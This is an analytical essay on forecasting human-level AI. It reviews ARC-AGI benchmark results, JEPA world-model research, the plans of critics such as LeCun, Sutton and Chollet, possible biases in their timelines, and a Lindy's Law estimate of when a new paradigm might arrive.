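Chollet's ARC puzzles are the best test case, because he designed them to be easy for people and hard for AI, and because his organization, ARC Prize, has published scores at every stage. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on the second version of the test. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified scores of 37.6% for the best commercial model and 54% for a refinement system, which has a language model propose a solution, check it and revise it. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

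| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Refinement system built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Frontier models | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
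| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the games.

Each Astra model has two scores because ARC Prize tested it in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's features for keeping the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressing long conversations. ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which GPT-6.2 Astra hasn't done yet.

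Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff guessed that AI would keep needing more moves than people, even in games it could solve. They had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of moves among those who finished it. Six months after the guess, GPT-6 Astra in the adapted setup used fewer moves than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

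It is harder to say whether Chollet's main argument failed. He and Knoop wrote in 2024 that deep learning alone was not enough and needed program synthesis. In the standard setup, Astra wrote notes that described each game as a compact algebra of objects, rules and planned moves. When the testers gave it a place to run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In one maze game, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

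This looks a lot like the combination Knoop and Chollet recommended, so they can fairly say they named a missing ingredient. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, nobody attached a separate program-search engine to Astra. After enough further training, a language model began writing symbolic models by itself, which the 2024 argument gave little reason to expect.

ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, and it had already said at the launch that solving ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. The games are also much tidier than the real world, with fixed rules and a definite end. Still, ARC Prize designs these tests to measure the gap between AI and AGI, and models have now closed most of the measured gap twice in two years.

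### What the critics' reply saves

The critics respond that the systems behind these results are not pure language models. Companies train them further by reinforcement learning and let them search through possible answers, run code and keep notes.

Several of the critics' earlier claims still hold. LeCun's view that a system can't plan well by producing one token after another holds because nobody now relies on such a system for the hardest problems. Knoop and Chollet's claim about deep learning alone holds at least where Astra writes and runs programs. Sutton's position also holds up fairly well, since trial-and-error learning is his field, though he still rejects starting from a language model.

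The reply doesn't apply to LeCun's claim about the table, which chatbots refuted without running any code, or to ARC Prize's guess about the number of moves, which was about AI in general. It also doesn't support LeCun's advice that people interested in human-level AI should stay away from language models, because the systems that got this far all started from one.

A claim that covers only pure language models doesn't help predict when AI will be able to do something, because no leading company limits itself to them.

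LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up better. Fortune (2026) quoted him in May as saying that systems which manipulate language are "completely helpless" there. "Completely" is too strong, since FutureSearch lists a score of 87% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on a test of reasoning about physical scenes, and 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a simulated robotics test. But household robots still lag well behind chatbots, and a good score in a simulator doesn't show that a robot can clear a dinner table. LeCun's complaint about the dinner table still holds, as does Marcus's prediction about the kitchen, though no JEPA system has cleared a table either.

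### What JEPA can do so far

The best-documented JEPA result on real robots dates from LeCun's time at Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and making it predict an abstract description of what was missing. They then froze that network and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how the description would change when a robot arm moved. The system compares many possible movements and makes the one whose predicted result is closest to a photograph of the goal. It then repeats the process with a new camera image.

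Researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, ten times per task in each. The system picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 16 of 20 attempts, and did the same with a box in 13 of 20. When the task was only to grasp the box, it succeeded in 5 of 20. Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations, placed the cup correctly in 3 of 20.

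The researchers gave the system a lot of help. For each pick-and-place task, they provided photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the goal, and they tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The system also needed 16 seconds to choose each movement, so an attempt to move a cup, which allowed up to 18 movements, could take nearly five minutes of computation.

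The team also tested Cosmos, an Nvidia model that predicts video pixel by pixel. It was slower, taking four minutes per movement, and never placed the cup. This supports one of LeCun's central arguments, that predicting an abstract description works better than predicting every pixel, though his own team ran the comparison. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, points out the drawback that JEPA produces no picture people can read, and that other software can't interpret its output without further training.

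Researchers have since made progress on JEPA's problem with collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train their network to make this quantity small:

error = ‖predicted description − actual description‖² + λ × (departure from a bell curve)

A collapsed network would make the first part zero, because it gives every input the same description and so always predicts correctly. But the second part would be large, because identical points are far from a bell curve. To keep both parts small, the network has to spread its descriptions out and still predict them. The researchers only have to tune λ, the weight on the second part, whereas the closest earlier method had six such settings. Their model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It does simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into position or getting from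 one room to another.

LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that machines would have to plan at several levels of detail, just as a person plans a trip before planning each step to the door. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) built a version of this with LeCun, who is listed under both New York University and AMI. The top level makes a rough plan covering a long period. The first predicted stage of that plan becomes the goal for the level below, and so on down to individual movements. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three.

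The higher levels left out the position of the robot's legs but kept its location in the maze, although no one had specified which mattered. The legs swing back and forth too fast to predict far ahead, so descriptions that had to be predictable over a long period omitted them. LeCun had argued that JEPA would learn to ignore unpredictable detail, and here it did. This happened much less in the tasks that involved handling objects. Adding a fourth level lowered the maze score to 63%, and in the block-pushing task even a third level made performance much worse, probably because the recordings were too short to train it.

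Collapse also recurred in a new form when Zhang and colleagues moved to video of real robots in many different rooms. The network learned to describe the room and ignore the arm, because a room is easy to predict, and its planning score fell to zero. They fixed this by also training the network to infer which action led from one description to the next. They then compared the planned arm movements with recordings of a human operator rather than running them on a robot, which the paper lists as a next step.

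Other groups have found weaknesses in the early models and improved on them quickly. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) tested LeWorldModel on ten simulated tasks, where it succeeded 50.9% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the paper's own system. On a task that required moving an object between two places, the scores were 2.8% and 83.3%. Much of the difference comes from an added component that learns to imitate recorded actions, which gives the planner sensible starting points. With the goal 100 steps away, the new system's success rate on four of the tasks dropped to 46.2%, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel. In November, *WARP-JEPA* (2026) made planning with H-JEPA models about 10 to 19 times faster on long tasks, also in simulation.

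Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) summed up an earlier batch of papers from LeCun's circle as support for the goal of JEPA and evidence that current models are brittle. That summary still seems fair. In March 2025 LeCun expected his approach to work at a small scale in three to five years, and H-JEPA is roughly the progress one would hope for by now if he is right. But research that never gets beyond small simulations could look the same at this stage.

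### What AMI Labs has released

Most of these papers come from universities and from LeCun's wider network, so they don't count as products of AMI Labs. According to FutureSearch, the company had announced no product, model, developer interface or benchmark result by mid-November 2026. It has an exclusive deal with the healthcare company Nabla, but that work could go on for years without a public release.

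Two recent results came close to showing an advantage over language models. In October, researchers linked to AMI reported that a JEPA model with 109 million parameters had beaten Qwen2.5-72B, a language model several hundred times larger. But they used their own measure, and Qwen2.5 is far from the best language model available. In another paper that month, researchers improved a robot arm's success rate, also on their laboratory's own test, but didn't compare their results with those of the leading language models.

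Neither result would count as the benchmark win before 2028 that FutureSearch gave a 15% chance in August, a figure the November update left unchanged. AMI itself would have to build the system and compare it with the best language models on a test that outsiders accept. LeBrun sees the two kinds of model as complementary, so he has little reason to arrange such a comparison.

The forecaster admits that his belief in language models may be the main reason AMI came last on every measure in his ranking of similar startups. A reader who leans towards LeCun could reasonably raise the 15%, but not by much, because several of the conditions depend on the company's decisions and would be just as hard to meet if JEPA worked perfectly.

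FutureSearch also estimated when AMI might match the generality of the leading companies' models, with a median of June 2038. That estimate is based mostly on comparisons with other startups and on the assumption that a new design takes a long time to catch up. It is much weaker evidence than the forecast for 2028, which at least starts from what AMI has published.

### OaK, program synthesis and Monty

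Nobody has built a complete OaK agent. The blogger galtay, who summarized Sutton's 2025 talk on the design, thought Sutton sounded excited about ideas he hadn't fully worked out. Sutton named inadequate learning algorithms as the biggest obstacle.

Some parts do exist. Sutton and others worked out the mathematics of options in the 1990s, including how an agent can learn what an option does and plan with it. There is also good evidence that the problem continual backprop tries to solve is real. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), including Sutton, trained ordinary networks on a sequence of 2,000 image tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. The networks had become worse at learning anything new,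 which is a separate problem from forgetting. Networks trained with continual backprop kept their ability to learn new tasks.

The largest missing part is a reliable way for a deep network to learn for as long as it runs, without either problem. Four years into the Alberta Plan, Sutton's main target is therefore still the second of its twelve steps, although the early steps may be the hardest.

Ndea has published even less that outsiders could evaluate. Chollet has described its plans in interviews, but the company doesn't seem to have released a system or a result on his own test, ARC-AGI. The ARC contest gives some idea of how well people do without the largest models. In 2025 the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents per puzzle. The best commercial model scored higher but cost $2.20 per puzzle, which gave Chollet's argument about efficiency some support at the time.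 The contest offers less support for a forecast of AGI by 2030, because all the highest scores since then have come from language model companies.

Hawkins's Monty is a working program, while no working version of OaK or of Ndea's system has been shown. Monty's published tests cover only household objects, and there is no sign yet of a machine that thinks like a person.

### The Go champion that came nine years early

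The Go projection in Sutton's old slides was wrong in the other direction, putting success too late. The best Go programs had improved steadily since programmers adopted a new kind of search based on random sampling about ten years earlier, and Sutton extended that trend to project a computer world champion in 2025. That was at least ten years away, but Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, about fourteen months later.

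The line on the chart showed the progress of one method. AlphaGo kept the search and guided it with deep networks that improved by playing millions of games against versions of themselves. Few people were better placed than Sutton to foresee this. Reinforcement learning is his field, he praised the recent success of deep learning in his slides, and AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, had been one of his PhD students (Schachtel, 2025).

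However, he wrote only that the trend "suggests" 2025. The same slides also predict, more generally, that methods relying on data and computing power beat methods relying on human ideas about how to solve a problem, and that prediction has held up very well. A single case also can't show that his forecasts are usually too late. But he used a steady trend in computing power to support his dates for human-level AI as well, and such a trend can't be used to predict when somebody will combine two existing methods.

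## Why critics of language models often expect human-level AI soon

Sutton supports his dates with a trend in computing power. Other critics have arrived at similar dates for other reasons, and anyone who wants to correct for bias has to ask why so many of them expect success soon. The facts may favour an early date, or the forecasts may reflect who the forecasters are, what they want or how people judge their own work. These explanations lead to different predictions.

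| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The facts favour an early date | Critics with no design of their own, who know the same facts, give similar dates |
| Optimists are the ones who build (selection effect) | Builders give earlier dates than other researchers, and did so before they started building |
| Founders need money and recruits | Their dates get earlier when they start a company |
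| People underestimate their own projects (planning fallacy) | Outsiders expect each project to take longer, and its deadlines slip |
| A goal within one's career motivates | Dates fall within the forecaster's own working life or lifetime |

Several of these can be true at once, and a biased forecaster can still turn out to be right.

### The brain, fast computers and a short list of problems

The human brain proves that matter can be arranged to produce human intelligence. Sutton also says, in Yicai's transcript of his remarks in Shanghai, that the brain's low power use proves digital computing has enormous room to improve. Hawkins has another reason for hope, because if the cortex consists of many copies of one unit, researchers may only have to understand that unit.

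None of this shows when human-level AI will arrive. Physicists have known for most of a century that nuclear fusion powers the Sun, but nobody has a commercial fusion power station.

Computing power seems more directly relevant to timing. When the hosts of Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* called Sutton's vision ambitious, he replied that it was within reach: "Here it's 2026, and our computers are so fast." Computing power is particularly important to his design, in which an OaK agent uses each generation of abstractions to form the next. According to The Decoder, only the available computing power limits how far it can go.

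But critics of language models can't rely heavily on this argument, since they think more computing won't fix a design that lacks something essential. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied decades of AI forecasts and objected to arguments that go straight from faster computers to AI. Such arguments work only if the forecaster has shown that AI needs no new insights, and the critics think it does. Fast computers may still help people find those insights. Maes and colleagues could train their small world model on one graphics chip in a few hours, so even a poorly funded laboratory could try many variants in a month.

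The third argument is that only a few ideas are missing. Sutton told Sequoia's hosts that there may be two key things, continual deep learning and a way for the agent to find the right abstractions. He said "we have a vision and inklings" of how to carry out all the steps of his plan. Carmack, his former partner, counted about half a dozen missing insights.

A list like this contains only the problems somebody has noticed. LeCun made the same point about his own plans when he warned of problems that researchers had not yet met. Suppose a critic counts two unsolved problems and expects to need five years for each, one after the other, or ten years in total. If solving each problem, including any newly revealed one, reveals another with probability q, the expected number of problems is 2/(1 − q). The expected total is then four problems and 20 years if q is 50%, or ten problems and 50 years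 if q is 80%, even though the critic's original list was correct.

The critics have run into new problems in their own research. Zhang and colleagues encountered collapse again, in a new form, when they moved to video of real robots, and Sutton's group found that networks can lose the ability to learn, in addition to forgetting what they have learned. A list of missing pieces can also be too long. Language models did well on the ARC tests and, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, did so without the separate program-search engine that Chollet's argument seemed to call for.

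Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, from insight. People can predict grind fairly well. Video game release dates, for example, are often too optimistic, but not wildly so. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was 153 years old in 2012, when nobody had a good way to estimate when someone would prove it. The computer-checked proof that Alpöge found with Claude came in November 2026. It is even harder to predict when someone will find the critics' missing ideas, because mathematicians at least knew exactly what they had to prove.

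The four critics also give similar dates, even though they list different missing ideas. There is no obvious reason why program synthesis, world models, lifelong reinforcement learning and a theory of the cortex should all take about the same time to develop. All four critics could cite the brain and cheap computing as reasons to expect human-level AI, but these are little help in predicting when it will arrive. Explanations about the forecasters therefore have to account for much of the similarity.

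### Dates within a lifetime

Researchers may find it easier to work towards something they expect to see. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, proposed a strong version of this idea, which he called the "Maes-Garreau law". It holds that people predict an exciting technology will arrive around the last date when they would still be alive to benefit from it. Pattie Maes of MIT had reportedly collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and found that each person's date matched the year they would turn seventy. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, says on its page *The Maes-Garreau Law* that nobody kept the data.

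Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which included a date for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. For 55 of these predictions, the two could also estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the 55 dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death. That is close to chance, since about nine would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each expected death.

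In a later version of the data, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. If people chose dates near the end of their lives, older forecasters would predict much shorter waits than younger ones, and the correlation would be strongly negative. The law might still hold for uploading, which could save a person from death more directly than human-level AI would.

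A rival theory is that researchers always predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years. This is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too late for anyone to prove him wrong during his career. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions, or 34%, were for 16 to 25 years ahead, and they called this weak evidence for the theory. They also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, and that both resembled 15 old predictions that had already failed.

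The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on an error, as Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had probably misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, not whether that person was an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and at least three other people were in both groups. The error doesn't affect the test of lifespans, which didn't divide people into experts and others.

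Armstrong then broke down the predictions by the forecaster's field. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. He called the data "incredibly sparse", but AGI researchers, the group most like today's critics, chose dates in that range most often.

The critics' forecasts don't fit either theory very well. Sutton has kept his median date at 2040 since about 2015, so his expected wait has fallen from 25 years to 14. If he always predicted AI in twenty years, he would now say 2046. Chollet's expected wait has also shortened, from ten years to five. He is decades younger than Sutton and could expect to live to a much later date, but his forecast is ten years earlier.

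Sutton has also worked without expecting to see the result. In 2003, when he had cancer and thought he was dying, he continued his research and took a job in Alberta. He told Sequoia Capital's hosts that he did this out of habit or vanity, probably habit. His case doesn't rule out motivation as an explanation for other people, and a predicted date can encourage researchers even if it doesn't match when they retire. But the testable versions of the theory have done poorly.

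### Optimists are the ones who build

Researchers who think a design will take 60 years have little reason to found a company around it. Suppose 1,000 researchers estimate how long a certain design would take to reach human-level AI. The true answer and their median estimate are both 40 years, and the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. About 159 of them will then estimate less than 20 years, and about 23 will estimate less than 10. If only those 23 start companies, the public will hear 23 founders all say that human-level AI is less than 10 years away, even if every founder is honest and careful.

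On the Sequoia podcast, Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab with Sutton, explained why large laboratories don't try to make AI run on far less power. He said he didn't see anyone in other research groups who believed it was possible, and that people who don't believe in it won't work through the technical problems. Oak Lab will stay small at first because everyone it hires has to come to see what the founders see, and "not everyone sees that". A team chosen this way will probably find the founders' dates for human-level AI reasonable.

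Past forecasts provide some evidence. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted a corrected version of the same database by field and compared the dates by which each person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. The table shows the medians for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Number of predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
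| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

People working on AGI expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. The gap was only about 5 years between the most optimistic members of the two groups, but at least 60 between the least optimistic. This fits the selection effect well, because both fields contain optimists, but someone who doesn't expect AGI until the next century is unlikely to choose to work on it.

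The groups are very small, and their predictions span at least twelve years, so some people had more recent information than others. AI Impacts also points out that AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it. Planning fallacy or wishful thinking could produce the same gap. For these reasons, AI Impacts treats about two decades as the probable upper limit on the selection effect between the two fields.

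AGI researchers might also have been right. If only optimists enter a field, their agreement is weaker evidence, but they can still be correct. If human-level AI arrives before 2042, halfway between the two medians, the AGI researchers' median will have been closer. Todd found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress while company leaders came closer, which gives the researchers' view some support.

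### Critics with no design of their own

If the selection effect matters, people who share the critics' doubts but aren't building an alternative should give later dates. For example, in 2025 one such writer on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well below 0.1%, and was more than 95% confident in that judgement. The writer didn't commit to a later date, and thought AGI might take more than a hundred years or far less.

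The writer admired Chollet's arguments against language models but called his forecast of AGI in about five years extremely dubious. The writer largely agreed with his criticism, but Chollet had founded a company to build an alternative, so the selection effect predicts that he would be the one to expect AGI sooner.

Part of the difference comes from how the writer defines AGI. It must learn from as few examples as a person does and be at least as reliable, even at tasks people get right 99.999% of the time. A system could do most jobs before it met that standard.

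The extreme confidence is also hard to justify. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post from April 2025 that appears to be by the same writer, argues that the missing discoveries could "easily take many decades". Its first reason for doubting an early date is that leading models performed poorly on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2. Nineteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. According to the post, a high score would be a sign of progress and not proof of AGI, but progress that fast should have raised any estimate as low as 0.1%. People who write sceptical posts are also a self-selected group, since somebody who thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2032 is unlikely to write a post announcing that it won't.

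Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, has given some of the latest dates of any well-known researcher. In Martin Ford's 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2200. In predictions posted on his blog in January 2018, he expected a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He only partly fits this group, because he spent much of his career on his own approach to robot intelligence. Both forecasts also predate ChatGPT, so they reflect his view of AI in general more than his view of language models.

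The critics most committed to a particular design have implied median forecasts for human-level AI ranging from about 2030 to the early 2040s. Critics who are less committed to a single design, such as Marcus and Booch, expect a longer wait, with forecasts that extend to around the end of the century.

The evidence for this pattern is limited. The group without designs has only two members, or four with Marcus and Booch, and people quote Brooks partly because his dates are so late. The group with designs is also hand-picked. The EA Forum writer listed LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and Hawkins together because all four had sounded hopeful about timing. A researcher who expected a rival design to take eighty years would probably not have been listed or covered in the news.

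Surveys offer a much larger but less exact comparison group. The April 2025 post cites a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence as evidence that most AI experts doubt scaling up language models could lead to AGI. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would outperform people at every task. If most researchers doubt language models and the typical researcher expects human-level AI around the middle of the century, doubt alone doesn't seem to lead to a forecast like 2030. But the two surveys questioned different people, and neither shows what the doubters in particular expected. The combined forecast can also change quickly, since the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in the same group's survey a year before.

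### Two founders and their money

Founders have a reason to promise quick results. If that explains why the critics expect human-level AI soon, their predicted dates should get earlier when they start companies. Two of the critics founded companies recently enough to allow a comparison of their predictions before and after.

Nichols reported the launch of Oak Lab on 14 July 2026. Five days later in Shanghai, Jin heard Sutton give his 10% chance for 2030, down from 25% in earlier years, and say that there was still a lot to do in the next ten to twenty years. That afternoon, Sutton told reporters that he was raising money for the company and that this was going quite well. Giving a lower estimate while raising money suggests that he did not choose it to attract investors.

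The passing of time accounts for most of the fall, so he wasn't being especially modest. But he did lower an attractive old figure instead of leaving it alone. His 50% for 2040 fits the funding explanation better, because it should have fallen too and didn't. Still, he had been giving that figure since long before Oak Lab, so habit explains it at least as well as fundraising does.

He sounded different when he spoke to investors. On Sequoia's podcast he called his goal "within reach", while in Shanghai he put the chance of achieving it by 2030 at one in ten. The two statements are consistent, since a goal can be within reach and still take twenty years. A founder's incentives may affect which true statements he makes more than they affect his estimates.

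LeCun's best-case forecast for human-level AI was less optimistic in April 2026, a few weeks after his startup AMI Labs raised its first billion dollars, than in early 2025, when he was at Meta. This is the opposite of what we would expect if he were predicting early dates to attract funding.

By then he already had the money. A forecast he gave investors privately that winter would be a better test, but none is public. The closest is his statement at the New Delhi summit in February that AGI was years away, which is too vague to help. A founder who wants investors to be patient may also have reason to describe the goal as distant.

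Commercial interest may instead affect what founders say about their rivals. When LeCun warned of an AI bubble in June, he also called Elon Musk's company xAI a failure. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reported this alongside the billion dollars for LeCun's own bet. His company, AMI, would benefit if money and researchers moved away from language models, no matter when human-level AI arrives. LeCun criticized language models for years before he had a company, so it can't be the source of his view, though it gives him a reason to keep repeating it.

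The cases of Sutton and LeCun are evidence against the simple version of the funding explanation, in which founders predict earlier dates to raise money. But they are weak evidence about founders in general, because both men have Turing Awards and could probably raise money on their reputations alone, whereas a little-known founder may need to promise more.

### Underestimating one's own project

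Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published the classic experiment on the planning fallacy in 1994. They asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses to predict when they would submit. On average the students predicted 34 days but took 55, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

The researchers also asked the students how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The average answer was 49 days, which was still about a week too short. Forecasts that seem to allow for bad luck may therefore still be too optimistic. Sutskever's upper figure of twenty years, for instance, may not cover what could go wrong.

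In other experiments for the same paper, people didn't show this optimism about somebody else's task. Armstrong and Sotala cite the paper for a similar point, that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take when they aren't directly involved. If the critics have the same bias, outsiders should expect the critics' projects to take longer than the critics themselves expect. That fits the one available comparison, in which AMI hopes for industrial use of its model in 2027 and FutureSearch's median for the company's first public product or model is May 2028. But a trial with an industrial partner could come well before a public release, so both dates could be right.

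If critics are too hopeful about their own designs, their deadlines should also slip. LeCun's best-case date did move later, by more years than had passed between his forecasts. Sutton's mistake about Go is indirectly consistent with this explanation, because he expected success about nine years later than it came, but was forecasting other people's programs. One forecast isn't enough to establish that he is more hopeful about his own.

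The students' theses were much easier to forecast than human-level AI. The students knew what a finished thesis looked like, thousands of others had completed one, and nobody had to discover a new principle. If people take 64% longer than they estimated on a task like that, their estimates could easily be much further off for research that depends on insight. They could also be too pessimistic, as Sutton was about Go, because insight sometimes comes earlier than expected.

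### How much to correct a forecast

The selection effect has the best support of these explanations, and the planning fallacy probably contributes too, but there is no reliable estimate of how much either one shortens forecasts. If Chollet's five-year estimate is too short by the same ratio as the students' estimates, AGI would take about eight years and arrive in 2033 instead of 2030. Adding the full 18-year gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers to his date gives 2048. That year is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, since some of the gap may reflect knowledge rather than bias. Adding the two corrections together would be wrong, because the planning fallacy may have caused part of the gap.

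A reader who thinks bias accounts for about half the gap would move Chollet's date nine years later, to 2039. Half is a guess, but the result is close to Sutton's median. Sutton's forecast needs less correction because it covers every route to human-level AI, not only his own project, and already leaves a 50% chance that human-level AI will not have arrived by 2040. LeCun's best cases need different treatment because he has said that everything would have to go right. The largest correction should go to an early date given without a probability or conditions by someone building the system.

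## Whether doubt about language models means more time

A date for one critic's design, however well corrected, is not yet a forecast for human-level AI, because language models or some other design might get there first. Let p be the chance that language models reach human-level AI by a certain year, and let q be the chance that another design does so by then if language models don't. The chance of human-level AI by that year is

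p + (1 − p)q

The table works this out for 2036, using invented values for three people.

| Person | p | q | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer in language models | 60% | 20% | 68% |
| Critic with a rival design | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Critic without one | 2% | 5% | 7% |

The two critics agree completely about language models, but one thinks human-level AI by 2036 is six times as likely as the other does, because doubt about language models determines p but not q.

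That doubt still matters. If the believer cut p to 2% and kept q at 20%, the total would fall from 68% to 22%. But nearly all of that 22% comes from q, so even proof that language models can't reach human-level AI would only lower the total to 20%.

Many doubters may put p above 2%. In one survey, 76% of AI experts called it unlikely that the current approach would lead to AGI. A commenter on the post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* pointed out that most of those experts could still put the chance at 10% or more. If p were 10%, the total for the critic without a design would rise from 7% to about 14%.

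A person's q may also change with p, in a direction that depends on why they doubt language models. Someone who thinks intelligence is much harder to build than people realize should lower both. Someone who agrees with LeCun that the missing part is a world model has a better idea of what to look for and might raise q, especially if companies would move their money to other designs once language models stalled.

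### An estimate from the age of the transformer

The blogger Scott Alexander has tried to estimate how soon a new approach might arrive, without relying on the critics' own dates. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), he accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI and asks how big an advance AI still needs. He pictures AI designs as a family tree. Today's chatbots all descend from the transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017, and the transformer descends from modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. If language models can't lead to AGI, he argues, AGI will grow from an older branch, and people will have to wait for an advance about as big as the one that started the branch leading to language models.

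To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last for about as long again as it already has. His earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, explains the rule with the example of a walker who knows nothing about geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, the walker should be very surprised to see it erupt within the hour, but if the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

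The rule has a simple mathematical form. Suppose an approach has led the field for a years, and we are looking at it at a random point in its time as leader. The share of that time already over is then equally likely to be any fraction from 0 to 1. The approach loses its lead within r more years if that share is at least a/(a + r), and the chance of this is

1 − a/(a + r) = r/(a + r)

For the second geyser, this gives 60/(10 + 60), or an 86% chance of an eruption within the hour. For the first, the chance is less than one in 800 million.

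The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so a is 9. The chance reaches 25% after three years, when r is a third of a, and 50% after nine, when r equals a. For an advance as big as deep learning, a is 16, so the chance reaches 25% after just over five years and 50% after sixteen. Alexander concluded that even people who think AGI needs an advance this big should see a 25% chance of getting it in the next three to five years. He noted that believers in language models expect AGI to take about that long.

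The same formula also gives a 25% chance that nothing replaces the transformer for at least 27 years (until 2053), and a 25% chance that an advance as big as deep learning takes 48 years or more.

### Which advance to count from

The result depends heavily on which past advance sets the value of *a*. Alexander did the calculation for the transformer and deep learning. His list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network that he dates to 1967, and the step-by-step reasoning that language models began to use in 2024. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten said he should have included backpropagation, which calculates how to change a network's weights and became widely known in 1986.

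| Next advance is as big as | a | 25% chance by | Median | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 2027 | 2028 | 83% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 38% |
| Backpropagation (1986) | 40 | 2039 | 2066 | 20% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 2046 | 2085 | 14% |

Using the rule requires deciding how far back the field went wrong. LeCun wants to keep deep learning, which suggests using the transformer's row. Hawkins's Monty learns without gradient descent, so if Hawkins is right about what AI needs, the backpropagation row fits better and the chance of a replacement within ten years is 20%.

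Alexander thinks AGI will probably use deep learning, because the human brain is a network of neurons and deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate how it learns. Several commenters objected that the resemblance is superficial, since the brain doesn't appear to use backpropagation and learns from far fewer examples. He replied that both kinds of network connect many simple units and adjust the connections in response to data, and that they belong in the same category, just as coal and nuclear plants are both power plants. This similarity is a fair reason to expect AGI to use some kind of network, but it doesn't show that the network will learn by backpropagation, and whether it does makes a large difference to when AGI arrives.

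Another commenter complained that the rule produces absurd forecasts. Counting from 1967, a forecaster in 2007 would have expected the next breakthrough forty years later, but in 2011 would have expected one the following year. Alexander answered that the aim is to estimate the typical time between breakthroughs, and that recent gaps deserve more weight because conditions may have changed.

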